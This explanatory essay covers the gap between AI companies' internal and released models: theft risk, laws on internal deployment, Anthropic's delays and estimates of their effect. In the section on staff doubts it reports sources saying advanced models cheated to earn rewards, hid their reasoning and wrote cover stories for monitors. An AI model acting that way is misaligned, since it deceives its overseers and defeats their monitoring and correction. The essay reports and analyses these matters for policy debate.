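Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end internal misuse by switching the model off, but somebody can still steal the stored weights. A company that cannot protect a model should therefore improve its security before training the model.

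The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports METR's central point, because a longer delay in releasing OpenAI's models would not have prevented it.

METR and AI Futures Notes start from similar worries but recommend different things. METR wants companies to test models before widespread internal use, monitor them inside the company, and tell the public more about unreleased models. It doesn't ask for earlier releases, and it considers testing before release probably necessary because it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to learn how to build weapons. If a company can inform the public through reports and outside inspections, there is less reason to release a model early for that purpose. But the company writes its own reports, and reading one is less convincing than using the model.

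*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds a commercial reason for keeping a model inside the company. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company that can automate their work can speed up its research more than its rivals can, and it may not want to sell them the same help. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is delaying a release for safety or for commercial advantage.

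Their recommendations include checking a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers don't share, before staff use it. They also propose limiting which employees have access, creating a board to oversee internal deployment, and giving government agencies a system card before that deployment begins. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos was a step in this direction, but it was even shorter than the three days external evaluators had with some versions before release.

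### What the law covers before release

The main public reporting duties in California and New York begin with release, so a model that is never released may never have a public report. Both states also regulate internal use to some extent. As Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, large developers must send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

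Large developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company might let ten researchers try a model, then a thousand, and then let it run experiments by itself overnight, without ever deciding that extensive use had begun.

Regulators can't easily check the summaries either, because companies don't have to include the underlying test results and neither law provides for independent verification. New York requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies have. California protects safety staff who report concerns, while New York's law has no equivalent protection.

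Internal models also change more often than products. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system might be far more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it might not have to report anything until the next quarterly summary.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to systems that a developer puts into service for its own use, which suggests that it does. But it exempts systems solely for scientific research and development, and some testing before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper first found the boundary unclear, then described the research exemption as narrow in a later version of their paper. Even on the later reading, a developer must provide the detailed report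 on a model only when it places the model on the market.

The wording of other laws may be less of an obstacle. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, including proposals, and found that most could be read as using "deploy" to cover more than public release. Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. The law's main penalty is a ban on release, which would have little effect on a company that isn't planning to release the model.

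AI Futures Notes raises the concern that rules like these widen the gap by making release harder than internal use. It makes the same objection to liability proposals, because a model that only staff use may not directly harm anyone. The concern is logical, but there is little evidence so far that the reporting laws have delayed releases. Lawmakers could narrow the difference by extending duties to internal models instead of relaxing those for released ones.

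### Staff who doubt that the best models can be released

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The Axios report draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

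The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Training by trial and error had made the models better at cheating to earn rewards. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Public evidence also showed the gap in ability. That month, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859.

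The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't say what share of employees agree with them. But they have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their account is worth taking seriously. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could hope to repair the faults in a few weeks. If the sources are right and nobody knows how to make a model safe, a delay has no natural end, and the company has to decide whether its own staff should keep using the model.

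Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, the outcome AI Futures Notes warns against. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, but slower releases don't address the risks of using models internally.

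### Delaying training and research as well

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two measures that go beyond release. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make later models more capable). During those two weeks, staff can still use the model for alignment, security and safety research.

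Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights, Scripps News reported. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company said no incident had prompted the decision.

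Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this wait to a "control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reaction. He also proposed compulsory risk assessments before training or internal deployment, which would fill part of the legal gap. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

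The AI Futures Project modelled how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates for waiting periods that a developer keeps up while AI takes over more and more of its research:

| Wait before research use | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
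| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The effect on office work is larger, probably because the company would build several more models before reaching that point and would have to wait after each one. The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All these figures are very uncertain.

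Delaying pretraining achieves much less. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime, so they will be further along when pretraining starts than they would have been in November.

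A six-week delay in one part of the work can therefore hardly delay the work as a whole. The six weeks can still be worthwhile, because their stated purpose is to improve security and alignment, and a stronger defence against theft would be valuable even if the next model arrived on the original date.

Anthropic's researchers wait two weeks to use a new frontier model, while its pause on general release lasts until the misuse filters improve. If that takes longer than two weeks, the gap between internal and public models still grows. By the essay's standard, Anthropic has slowed internal use too little to justify the delay in release.

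Some critics want much more than a delayed release. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Representative Greg Casar has proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

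### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not when it starts training one. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for the original November date and the delay, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. In the meantime, Anthropic kept selling new versions, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

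There is some reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run for more than a month, and a company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a share prospectus. On this basis, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, but notes that nobody outside the company can confirm the dates.

The 14-day rule is harder to check because it depends on why someone uses the model. An engineer might ask the model to speed up the software that runs all the company's experiments, which would help safety research and capabilities research equally. Anthropic decides how to classify such work and has not said that anyone will inspect the records.

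METR's staff inside Anthropic could do much of this. They could confirm the date pretraining starts and examine a sample of the jobs that used a new model in its first two weeks. Neither task would require Anthropic to publish its research. Until somebody does, outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's word.

### Misuse and the middle course

The case against delaying release is weakest for a model that could help someone kill a large number of people. An attacker can't get help from a model kept inside the company unless they work there or steal it. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying release helps prevent misuse in the near term. It says the effect over one to five years is unclear, and the long-term effect is probably harmful because society would be less prepared for what came later.

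The essay also judged, in mid-2026, that the risk of a catastrophe from models like Mythos was quite low. That judgement may not hold for newer models, since OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September. The kind of attack a model could assist also matters. Software makers can use the same model to find and repair flaws, but there is no equally quick defence against a new disease. Being better prepared in five years would do little to help if a release makes a pandemic possible this year.

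Releasing a model also helps competitors, which is plausibly the biggest drawback, according to the essay. Other developers can use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Powerful AI would then arrive sooner, and the leading company would have less time to be careful. A developer can try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do, but it can't easily tell AI research from other programming.

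A limited release avoids some of these problems. It gives defenders a head start, and the company can also give access to independent safety researchers and government experts. But AI Futures Notes argues that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one.

That seems too pessimistic about research and defence, where a few hundred well-chosen organisations can do a lot. It is more convincing about public awareness, because people who have never used a model will find it harder to judge what it can do. It is also right about power, since the company chooses who gets the model and can take it away. A government or an independent body could choose some of the participants, including the company's critics, but those participants would still depend on the company for access.

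Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a related compromise under discussion, in which customers would get business, science or mathematics products built on an advanced model, without access to everything the model can do. This would let more people benefit while keeping the most dangerous abilities out of their reach. It would not reduce the risks inside the company, where staff would still use the full model to build the next one.
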